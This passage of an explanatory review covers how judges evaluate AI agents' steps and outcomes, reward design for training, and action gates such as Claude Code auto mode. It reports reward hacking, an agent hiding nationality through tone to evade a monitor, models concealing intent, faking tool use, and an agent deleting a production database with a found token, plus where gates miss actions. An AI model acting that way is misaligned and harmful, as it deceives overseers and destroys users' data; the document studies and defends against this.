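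Of 1,131 flags, 555 marked a real error with a correct explanation, 289 marked a real error with a bad explanation, and 287, or 25 percent, were unwarranted. In one unwarranted flag, the judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step in a coding task. The unwarranted share was 41 percent for GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning, 16 percent for the same model with more reasoning, and 13 percent for Qwen3-235B. However, Qwen3-235B found only 216 real errors on the same runs, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B with more reasoning.

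These figures measure how often a flag is wrong, not the false-alarm rate. They don't show how many errors all the judges missed, because the reviewers looked only at flagged steps. They also don't show how much the lack of later evidence reduced the judges' accuracy. Some of the 287 unwarranted flags were probably avoidable at the time, while others may have looked wrong only once the reviewers saw what happened next. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same judge the same steps with and without the rest of the run.

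### How well judges assess steps

Even when judges can see the whole run, they often disagree with people about individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, two people labelled each of 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, agreed on 89.1 percent of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84 percent of steps.

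The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6 percent of steps. A judge that called every step correct would score about 63 percent, by a rough calculation from the benchmark's label counts. Gemini identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no error, in only 65.8 percent of runs. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning did so in 57.5 percent. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may do better.

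In the benchmark's detailed error analysis, which covers two judges, both too often labelled steps correct and had the most trouble recognising neutral steps. On the longest quarter of runs in each set of tasks, the judges' accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, and their accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points.

*OSWorld-Pro* divides each of its 305 computer tasks into subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet and then adding totals to it. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step advanced it, and whether the step completed it. A step counts as an advance only if it produces an observable change towards the subgoal. Checking work that the agent has already confirmed doesn't count, but a check that reveals a mistake may.

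An experienced reviewer labelled each run before seeing the first annotator's work. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people always agree. The other columns give macro-F1 out of 100, a measure of accuracy that weights "yes" and "no" answers equally. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about the step | Human agreement (kappa) | Human score | Judge's score |
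|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step advance it? | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at telling what the agent was trying to do and whether it had finished, but much worse at telling whether a step helped. Whether a step helped is sometimes ambiguous even with the screen in view. A menu option may seem missing until the agent opens the right submenu, and an edit that adds a feature but also introduces a bug may or may not count as progress.

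People also disagreed with each other more on those questions, but far less than the judge disagreed with them. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Sol called subgoals infeasible 9.7 percent of the time with no reasoning and 5.1 percent at the highest setting, compared with 15.3 percent for people. The gap can't be explained by the judge missing later evidence, because it read the entire run in one request.

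Progress is also only a proxy for how much a step helps the agent finish the task. A step can change the screen in the right direction and still make the agent less likely to finish. But the labels do reveal wasted steps that a final check would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 steps that were irrelevant to the goal.

### How well judges assess whole tasks

A model comes much closer to human accuracy when it judges completion instead of progress. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run for 94.1 percent of subgoals, compared with 95.6 percent for the human reviewers. The two skills are related, though. Across the 20 judges in *AgentProcessBench*, accuracy on steps and accuracy on the final result had a correlation of 0.81.

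Tools can help considerably when a judge must decide whether an entire task succeeded. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea by giving a judge tools to find and read an agent's files. They tested the judge on 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a particular folder. Three experts assessed three coding agents against these requirements, then debated their differences until they agreed.

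With access to the agents' recorded runs, the tool-using judge matched the experts' consensus on 87 to 92 percent of requirements, depending on the agent. A judge without tools matched it on 69 to 72 percent. Before the debate, the individual experts had matched it on 76 to 93 percent, so even a human verdict on finished work was not very reliable. The tool-using judge did worse when it had access to its earlier verdicts, because one mistake led to others.

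*AJ-Bench*, a broader and more recent test, has 516 runs on 155 tasks in web search, file and database work, and office software. All the judges can read what the agent did or reported. Those with tools can also browse the web or inspect a reconstruction of the final files, database or screen. The main measure is F1, which here combines the share of accepted work that is correct with the share of correct work that the judge accepts.

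Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. With tools, DeepSeek beat Gemini 3 Pro, whose 75 was the highest score without tools. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted everything would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

Tools help more when the evidence isn't already in the record. They improved GPT-5 mini's score by 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, where much of the result is visible only in the finished slides, but by only 2 points on database tasks. In a smaller test with other models, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 70 to 63.

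A judge can also score higher while making more errors of one kind. On searches that required several linked findings, tools cut DeepSeek's false-alarm rate from 49 to 17 percent but raised its miss rate from 21 to 36 percent, so it accepted far more correct answers but also more wrong ones. That would suit a developer who wants to avoid discarding good work, but not one who relies on the judge to stop bad answers.

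Most of the remaining errors came from how the judge used the evidence. In one task, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction. It then accepted the work because it considered the agent's reading "defensible". On file tasks, misread tool results and faulty reasoning from correct evidence together made up more than 90 percent of DeepSeek's errors.

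### When to require a procedure

Judges may be better at assessing results than progress, but Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue against ignoring the steps when the result is good in critical uses such as medicine, law and finance. An agent can reach a correct answer by reading only a summary, by recalling a fact that may be out of date, or by pretending to have run a calculation. The same habits will produce wrong answers elsewhere, and a user who sees only the answer has no warning.

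They propose a compliance checklist, a set of yes-or-no questions about what the agent did, with more weight on the riskier steps. A judge answers them from the full run. In a small study, they wrote 133 questions for 20 research tasks. One task was to find the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a particular Formula 1 race:

- GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. It lost points for adding up the total itself instead of using the code tool.
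- GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but gave the wrong answer because of a reasoning error.
- o3-mini scored 25 and also gave the wrong answer. It skipped the race calendar, named the wrong race and pretended to use the code tool.

The first two results show that an agent can comply and still get the wrong answer, or fail to comply and still get the right one. The third is the kind of behaviour the checklist is meant to catch, and it would have been just as worrying if the answer had happened to be right.

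Questions about procedure also seem easier for a judge to answer. GPT-4.1's answers matched human ones on 96 to 98 percent of the checklist questions. A judge can check the record to see whether an agent used a search tool, but to decide whether a step advanced the task, it has to work out what the task still needed. The comparison with *OSWorld-Pro* is loose because the tasks and judges were different.

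One objection to a checklist is that it penalises valid but unusual methods. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points over a sum it got right, and Sahoo and colleagues found such solutions among the runs they had scored as lucky. Mohammadi's extra rule about the order of steps also flagged many of the support agent's runs, mostly for escalating more than once. A second escalation departs from the script and may waste a colleague's time, but it isn't necessarily a fault, because it doesn't skip a safeguard or pay out money.

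Gritta and colleagues accept much of this. They note that an agent can take many routes to an answer, and that it is hard to write precise questions without ruling some of them out. A run with a correct answer and a low compliance score might have taken a dangerous shortcut or found a good new method, so they recommend examining such runs more closely.

The best reply is that developers can require a procedure only where it matters. In the paper's example, an agent that already knows a web address may skip the search for it, but may not rely on memory for a critical fact when it could look up the current one. On the support desk, the agent must check eligibility before making the payment because the money may be hard to recover. It matters much less whether the agent reads the policy before or after looking up the order. Some steps are also owed to someone in their own right, such as the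 notice that the bank's customer never received in Yu and colleagues' example, so no alternative can replace them.

This reply works only if someone can tell in advance which steps matter. Gritta and colleagues think this still requires experts in the field, who must also revise the questions as tools change. They found no set of weights that would suit every use. A checklist written this way will miss dangerous shortcuts that the experts did not foresee, so a judge still has to decide whether those steps were sensible.

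## Judges as training signals

When developers train an agent on a judge's verdicts, the agent also learns from the judge's errors. If the judge repeatedly flags a sound step as a mistake, for example, the agent learns to avoid that step. Training also favours whatever behaviour scores well, so it can expose weaknesses in the judge that rarely show up in ordinary runs.

### How a score changes an agent

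In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, a judge scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score serves as the agent's reward. Many current methods have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the runs with one another. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, give the usual formula:

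advantage of a run = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes the actions in a run more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the support agent attempts the kettle refund in four runs, and an outcome judge scores one run 1 and the other three 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful run has an advantage of +1.5 and each failed run has −0.5.

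Every step in a run receives the same advantage. If a failed run contains 199 sound steps and one mistake, training makes all 200 less likely. The credit-assignment problem is working out how much each step contributed to the result.

Given enough runs, outcome scores can distinguish sound steps from wrong ones. Sound steps lose credit in failed runs but regain it in successful ones, while wrong steps appear mostly in failures. This takes more runs when each run is longer, because each score has to cover more steps.

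Success can also become too rare to learn from. If a task has 200 steps that must all be right, an agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time succeeds in about 0.2 percent of its runs. A group of eight runs would then all fail 98 percent of the time. When that happens, every run has the same score, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that the same happens when every run in the group succeeds. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves for a synthetic task that the useful signal from an all-or-nothing outcome reward shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

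A judge that scores steps can tell failed runs apart. If one of the eight runs found the right order and the others didn't, their step scores differ, and the agent can learn from the difference. A process reward model produces these scores automatically. It learns to score steps from human labels, another model's labels, or estimates of the agent's chance of success.

### Origins in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on language models that solve mathematics problems in written steps, where the final answer is easy to check. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the rates of wrong answers and faulty reasoning. Feedback on answers alone was enough to make wrong answers rare, and it needed fewer labels than feedback on steps. Feedback on the steps, or a learned approximation of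 it, helped make faulty reasoning rare as well. They recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one reward model on whether final answers were correct and another on human labels for individual steps. There were 800,000 step labels, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The two kinds of feedback therefore gave the same information about correct solutions, but the step labels also showed where each incorrect solution first went wrong.

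Each reward model then selected one of many solutions to each problem. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that the individual steps were correct, and it selected better solutions than the outcome model did. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8 percent.

That comparison shows that step labels can produce a better judge, but not that a model trained on the judge's scores would solve more problems. During training the solver can adapt to the judge, which it can't do when the judge only chooses from a fixed set of solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that process reward models had worked well for choosing among solutions but rarely for training, and that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed them among their unsuccessful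 attempts. Steps are also easier to judge in mathematics. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the solver writes it, while the value of an agent's search may depend on a result that nobody could have predicted.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding progress

Suppose a correct refund earns the support agent 1 point, and each step the judge approves earns another 0.3. An agent that looks up the order, checks eligibility and issues the refund earns 1.9. If it first looks up the order ten more times, and the judge approves each lookup, it earns 4.9. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore keep looking up orders until it nears its step limit. The judge could penalise repeated lookups, but the agent might then start rereading policies.

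Researchers ran into this problem long before language models. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting rewards. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them, now known as potential-based shaping.

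The developer first gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential, which usually reflects how close the task is to completion. A step that takes the agent from state s to state s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a three-step run add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

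The intermediate potentials cancel, however many steps the run has. If the developer sets the potential of every finished run to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every run that starts from the same state, so adding it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

For the support desk agent, a developer might set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent finds the order, 0.6 once it confirms eligibility, and 0 when the run ends.

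| Step | Change in potential | Shaping reward | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 0 → 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Checks eligibility | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Issues the right refund and ends the run | 0.6 → 0 | −0.6 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Whole run | 0 → 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A second lookup would earn nothing, because the potential would stay at 0.3. If the agent issued the wrong refund, the last step would earn −0.6 and the whole run would total 0. The agent gets credit for early progress immediately, but keeps it only if it finishes the job.

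If the developer uses the chance of success, S, as the potential until the run ends, each step's total reward equals its contribution as defined in the previous section. Rewarding steps for following the procedure, or for being sensible at the time, isn't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or rescaling the original reward may alter the best behaviour, unless the developer knows more about the task. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), training goes wrong in a particular task if an action that is worse for the outcome leads to a larger total step reward, because the agent chooses the action with the largest total.

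Step scores derived from the chance of success can therefore go wrong too if they reward its level instead of its change. An agent that stays at a 90 percent chance of success for ten steps would collect 9 points for waiting. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) constructed a task in which the behaviour with the highest sum of such scores falls at least a third of a point short of the best possible result, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also proved that scoring each action by the average chance of success after it, minus the chance before it, always preserves the best behaviour. The average is taken over the action's possible results, as it was in the previous section, where the failed email search scored zero.

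Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, so it can help an agent reach its goal sooner without distorting that goal, but it can't correct a goal that overlooks something important. If the outcome judge gives full marks to a refund issued without an eligibility check, skipping the check remains as good a strategy as it was without shaping. To teach the agent to check, the developer has to add a reward that does change the best behaviour, such as a penalty for refunding without a check.

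### How much an outcome score can teach

Jia and colleagues also found that learning from one outcome score per run is statistically no harder than learning from a score for each step, up to factors polynomial in the length of the run. Outcome scores may thus require more runs, but the number needn't grow exponentially with length.

Their method starts from N past runs. Each has a complete record of its steps and a total reward, which is the sum of unknown rewards for the individual steps. The learner searches a set of candidate functions for the one whose step rewards, added up over each run, come closest to the recorded totals. It can then pass these estimated step rewards to any training method that needs them. For a new way of behaving, called a policy, the theorem limits the error in its predicted average reward:

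error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

H is the number of steps in a run, |R| is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the probability that the limit fails to hold. C measures how well the past runs cover the new policy's behaviour. For each combination of a situation and an action, the new policy's frequency is divided by the old policy's, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy escalates expired orders 20 times as often as the old one, C is at least 20. If the old policy never escalated them, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

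This kind of coverage is enough, which is surprising because the estimated rewards could be too high for lookups and too low for refunds, with the two errors cancelling in every past run. The errors would no longer cancel under a new policy that combined the steps differently. Jia and colleagues show that such errors must be small if many runs pass through the same situations. Suppose many past runs reach the point where the agent has found the order and confirmed eligibility, but arrive there and continue in different ways. The errors before that point would have to cancel those after it in nearly every combination, which is possible only if neither varies much.

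The argument relies on runs with different histories arriving at the same situation. An agent built on a language model usually bases each action on the whole record so far, so two runs that differ at step 3 are still in different situations at step 180. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state is the entire text, their condition amounts to covering whole runs, which is far more demanding. If the new agent is 10 percent more likely than the old one to take each of the 200 actions in a run, it is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely to produce the whole run.

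The number of runs needed can rise quickly even when growth is polynomial. According to the formula, doubling the length of the runs requires eight times as many runs to guarantee the same accuracy, even if coverage stays the same. This is an upper bound, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could lower it.

The theorem also covers only learning from a fixed set of past runs, whereas agents in training usually generate new runs as they improve. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the gap between outcome and step feedback can be exponential in that case.

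The theorem's most important assumption for silent faults is that the total reward reflects every step reward, so the theorem compares two ways of reporting the same information. If an outcome judge can't see that the agent skipped an eligibility check, the total won't include the penalty, no matter how much data is collected. Where the outcome judge does see everything that matters, Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step feedback probably comes from the limits of current training methods.

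### Step rewards in trained agents

Agents trained on step scores have improved considerably in some experiments. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a small model to do household tasks in a text-based game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model estimated the agent's chance of success after each action, based on 10,000 of the agent's earlier runs. Choudhury alternated between training the agent and retraining the reward model on the agent's new runs. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 65 to 88 percent.

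But when training against one version of the reward model continued past 400 updates, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent while the reward model's scores kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well with a judge without doing what the judge was meant to reward. Choudhury tried to detect it with several reward models, each trained on a different part of the data, but their scores all rose too. The problem was visible only in the success rate, so a developer who trains on step scores still needs an outcome judge to know when to stop.

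This failure occurred because the agent had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, a particular risk once the agent's behaviour moves away from the runs used to train the reward model. Retraining the reward model on newer runs reduced the problem. Repeating steps for extra points can't explain the failure, because Choudhury's method optimised the score of each action separately.

Training on the sum of step scores can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues tried this with mathematics models, training collapsed almost at once. In their example, a solution began with three steps of general thinking, which scored well, followed by six steps of solving, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solving steps less likely, so the model learned to think without solving the problem.

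Their fix was to score a solution by its worst step. A model can't make up for a bad step by adding good ones, and the score no longer grows with length. Models trained this way matched models rewarded for correct final answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. Results were best when training also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems, so some outcome feedback was still useful. However, the worst-step rule suits proofs, which a single error can invalidate, better than agent runs, where the agent may correct a mistake later.

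Zhao and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons on agents. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools, using 716 tasks from 43 films, and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The tasks were to select, order and trim shots, and to finish the edit with sound and transitions. The outcome reward combined automatic checks with a language model's assessment of the finished work, depending on the task. In some versions, a different language model also scored each step.

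| Training | Score on all tasks | Score on finishing the edit | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus step rewards throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus step rewards that fade to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

When trained with step rewards throughout, the agent inspected more images, reasoned longer and called more tools, but often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. After about 30 of the 50 updates, its step scores kept rising while its outcome scores fell. The agent ended up worse than the untrained model at selecting shots. Each step score affected only the step it described, so the agent gained nothing directly from a higher total. It seems to have learned to overuse the kinds of steps that the judge scored highly.

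Fading the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept most of the early benefit. On the task of finishing the edit, where runs averaged more than 60 turns with outcome training alone, training with faded step rewards scored 45 percent higher than outcome training. The two methods had similar scores on the three tasks with shorter runs. The step judge also found the most even mix of good and bad steps in the untrained model's runs on the edit task, and a single score for the whole run should be least informative when the mix is even.

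The results support the idea that step rewards help most on long tasks, but they cover only one model and one kind of work. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade out the rewards after seeing when the fixed version started to fail. A developer working on a new task wouldn't know that timing in advance and would have to watch the outcome scores to find it.

Other work reports gains from step rewards without this failure. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents trained with step rewards outperformed agents trained on outcomes alone, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps. By then, the outcome-trained agents varied much less in what they tried.

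Li and Shi used step-level rewards to teach rules that the outcome reward ignores. They argue that software can often identify a forbidden action reliably, but that judging whether an action makes progress is much harder. Their program checks each action against fixed rules, penalises violations such as acting before verifying a precondition, and gives credit for the required action. The outcome reward still covers the task itself.

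On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone learned to solve the task but broke a rule in nearly every run. Agents trained with the penalties also had a high success rate, and they almost never broke a rule. On TerminalBench, where agents work in a real command line, the penalties reduced destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The success rate was 10 percent with the penalties and 12 percent without them, which is within the variation between training runs. The small model rarely solved these tasks either way, so the test provides little evidence about whether penalties would prevent destructive actions by a more capable agent.

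Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by not acting. They therefore recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress. On the support desk, a penalty for refunding without a check would work if the outcome reward still made refunds worth issuing.

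Rewards for progress helped when software could measure that progress. In theorem proving, a proof checker can count the goals that remain, and a reward for reducing that number brought a small model to 90 percent success in an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards alone. But in software repair, many models passed none of the tests in any of their early runs, so a reward for the share of tests passed was always zero and they learned nothing from it. A developer can check for this problem before training by running the untrained agent a few times and seeing whether its step scores differ.

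### Approving steps on foresight

Even when a judge scores every step, ordinary reinforcement learning also gives each step credit for later rewards. This lets an agent learn to plan, but also to set up later reward hacking. Suppose the support agent adds a note to a customer's file at step 3 that makes the judge more lenient about a refund at step 6. Training will reinforce adding the note because of the later reward, even if nobody would have approved of it for that purpose.

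Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that wouldn't have earned the reward separately. Their method, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive by training each action only on its own immediate reward and approval:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action that maximises its reward now plus the expected rewards of all later steps.
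- MONA: choose the action that maximises its reward now plus the overseer's approval now.

The overseer, a person or a model, bases its approval of an action on how useful the action seems likely to be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. In the example, the overseer would judge the note on the customer's file at step 3, and the refund at step 6 would not add to the note's approval.

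Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a language model, using the same rewards for both methods. In one task, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the thorough ones.

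In the other task, the agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the agent scored about as well as was possible without it.

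The monitor's penalty may not have caused the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) separately found that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their reasoning taught them to hide their intent and didn't stop most of the misbehaviour.

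MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten loan application. The agent learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the decisions depended on nationality again. The requirement rules out process reward models that learn from how runs turned out, like Choudhury's. Timing also matters, because a judge that rules before an action runs can't know its result, while a run reviewer would have to assess each step without seeing the rest of the run.

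An agent can still mislead the overseer within a single step. The support agent could earn approval by writing a persuasive but false justification in the same step as the refund. In the programming task, the agent could write code that just returned the answers its tests expected. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can usually detect such tricks more easily than a plan spread over many steps, if each step is small enough to evaluate. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks, so an agent might still carry one out for other reasons.

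MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mentioned a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. For that reason, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

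A compromise is to let training count rewards from the next few steps. In a simple grid world, an agent had to push a block into a hole but could earn more by blocking the camera that watched the hole. Looking further ahead generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

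Poor approvals could seriously limit MONA for long-running agents. The method relies on a judge to predict whether a step will help, and the judge in *OSWorld-Pro* struggled even in hindsight to tell whether a step had helped.

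## Checking an action before it runs

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single call to the company's cloud provider removed the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The main argument for gates, which judge an action before it runs, is that an outcome judge can report a loss like this but can't reverse it.

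### When the argument holds

The argument for checking an action before it runs has three premises: the action is irreversible, a judge can recognise the danger beforehand, and the check is accurate enough to prevent more harm than it causes.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the action. PocketOS did get its data back. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers of the cloud provider Railway had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they made it through the dashboard, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the interface, so the agent's command could now be undone even if a judge ruled on it an hour later.

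A late judge can't undo everything, though. PocketOS's customers still lost 30 hours even though the database was recovered, and nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it out. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shows a coding agent its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On a benchmark that includes leaks as well as deletions, 21 percent of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with 20 percent when the agent ran with no approval system.

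The danger may also be invisible before the action runs. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command for deleting old build files and rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the build files, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A gate that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart, just as a judge that reads only the reply can't tell whether the agent skipped a check when it issued a refund.

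Wu and colleagues propose running the command first in an isolated copy of the project. A judge then reads a short report of what the command changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They tested this on 102 tasks with a hidden deletion or overwrite, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Without the report, the judge blocked 62 percent of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1 percent of the twins and 84 percent of the harmful commands. When the judge instead had to predict the effects from the project's files, it prevented about as much harm but still blocked 62 percent of the twins, because its predictions were uncertain.

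A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the copy. The PocketOS command went to a remote server, so a trial with the network switched off would have recorded an attempted connection but not shown that the command would delete a database. The text of the command included the deletion, but it identified the volume only by a code. A judge reading it could have seen that the agent was about to delete something, but not that a business depended on it.

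A check that misses most dangerous actions gives little protection, and one that keeps stopping safe actions encourages people to ignore it or switch it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve most commands. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so the problem seems to be the constant small requests rather than a general unwillingness to object.

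### Which actions auto mode checks

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, has a language model approve actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its developers tuned it for honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, and for overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. The PocketOS deletion fits the second description. By Railway's account, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, found an access token on the user's machine, and decided that deleting the volume was a reasonable step.

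Most actions run without the judge checking them. The agent can read and search files because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review and reverse the edits. Users can also exempt particular commands, such as the one that runs their tests. Auto mode suspends broader exemptions, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because the agent could do almost anything under them. The judge checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files outside the project.

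The exemption for project files assumes that editing them is safe. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested that assumption on 128 software-operations requests, such as cleaning up old files or cancelling jobs. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37 percent were edits to project files and so bypassed the judge. When the usual clean-up command was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. Edits to certain protected files now go to the judge even when they are inside the project, according to the product's current documentation (Anthropic, *Permission modes*).

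### A fast check and a reasoned one

The judge first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the judge rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower second check runs only occasionally.

An action therefore runs if either check allows it. Let f₁ and m₁ be the false-alarm and miss rates of the first check, and f₂ and m₂ those of the second on the actions it receives. For the two together,

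false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

The second check can only lower the false-alarm rate and can only raise the miss rate. Anthropic measured both effects in March 2026.

| Test set | Error measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
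| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The formulas imply that the second check cleared about 95 percent of the first check's false alarms, but also about 11 percent of the overeager actions the first check had caught.

The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for safety and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 10 to about 30 percent. The set is small because it includes only actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. The judge also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

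Whether these rates are good enough depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one in every 10,000 actions that reach the judge is dangerous. At the March rates, the gate would prevent an average of 0.83 dangerous actions per 10,000 and wrongly block 40 safe ones. The gate would be worth having if a dangerous action did more than about 48 times the harm of a wrongful block. Losing a database easily meets that condition when a wrongful block only makes the agent try once more, but leaving a folder untidy but recoverable may not.

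### What the judge is shown

The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the March design, the software removed everything else, including the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the judge with a claim such as "the user already approved this". Removing the tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted in a file or web page.

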